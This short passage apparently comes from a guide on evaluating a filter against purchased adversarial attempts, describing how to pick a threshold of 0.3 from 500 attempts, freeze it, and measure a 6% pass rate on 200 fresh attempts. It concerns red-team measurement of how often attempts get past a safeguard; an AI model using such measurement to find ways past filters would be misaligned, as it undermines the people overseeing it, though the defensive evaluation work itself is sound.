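A developer can keep the cost down by waiting until the filter is nearly final before buying new attempts. In the example, the first 500 attempts are good enough to choose a threshold of 0.3. The developer can then freeze that threshold and pay for 200 new attempts against it. If 12 of them pass, the measured success rate is 6%, with a margin of error that depends on how many people made the attempts.
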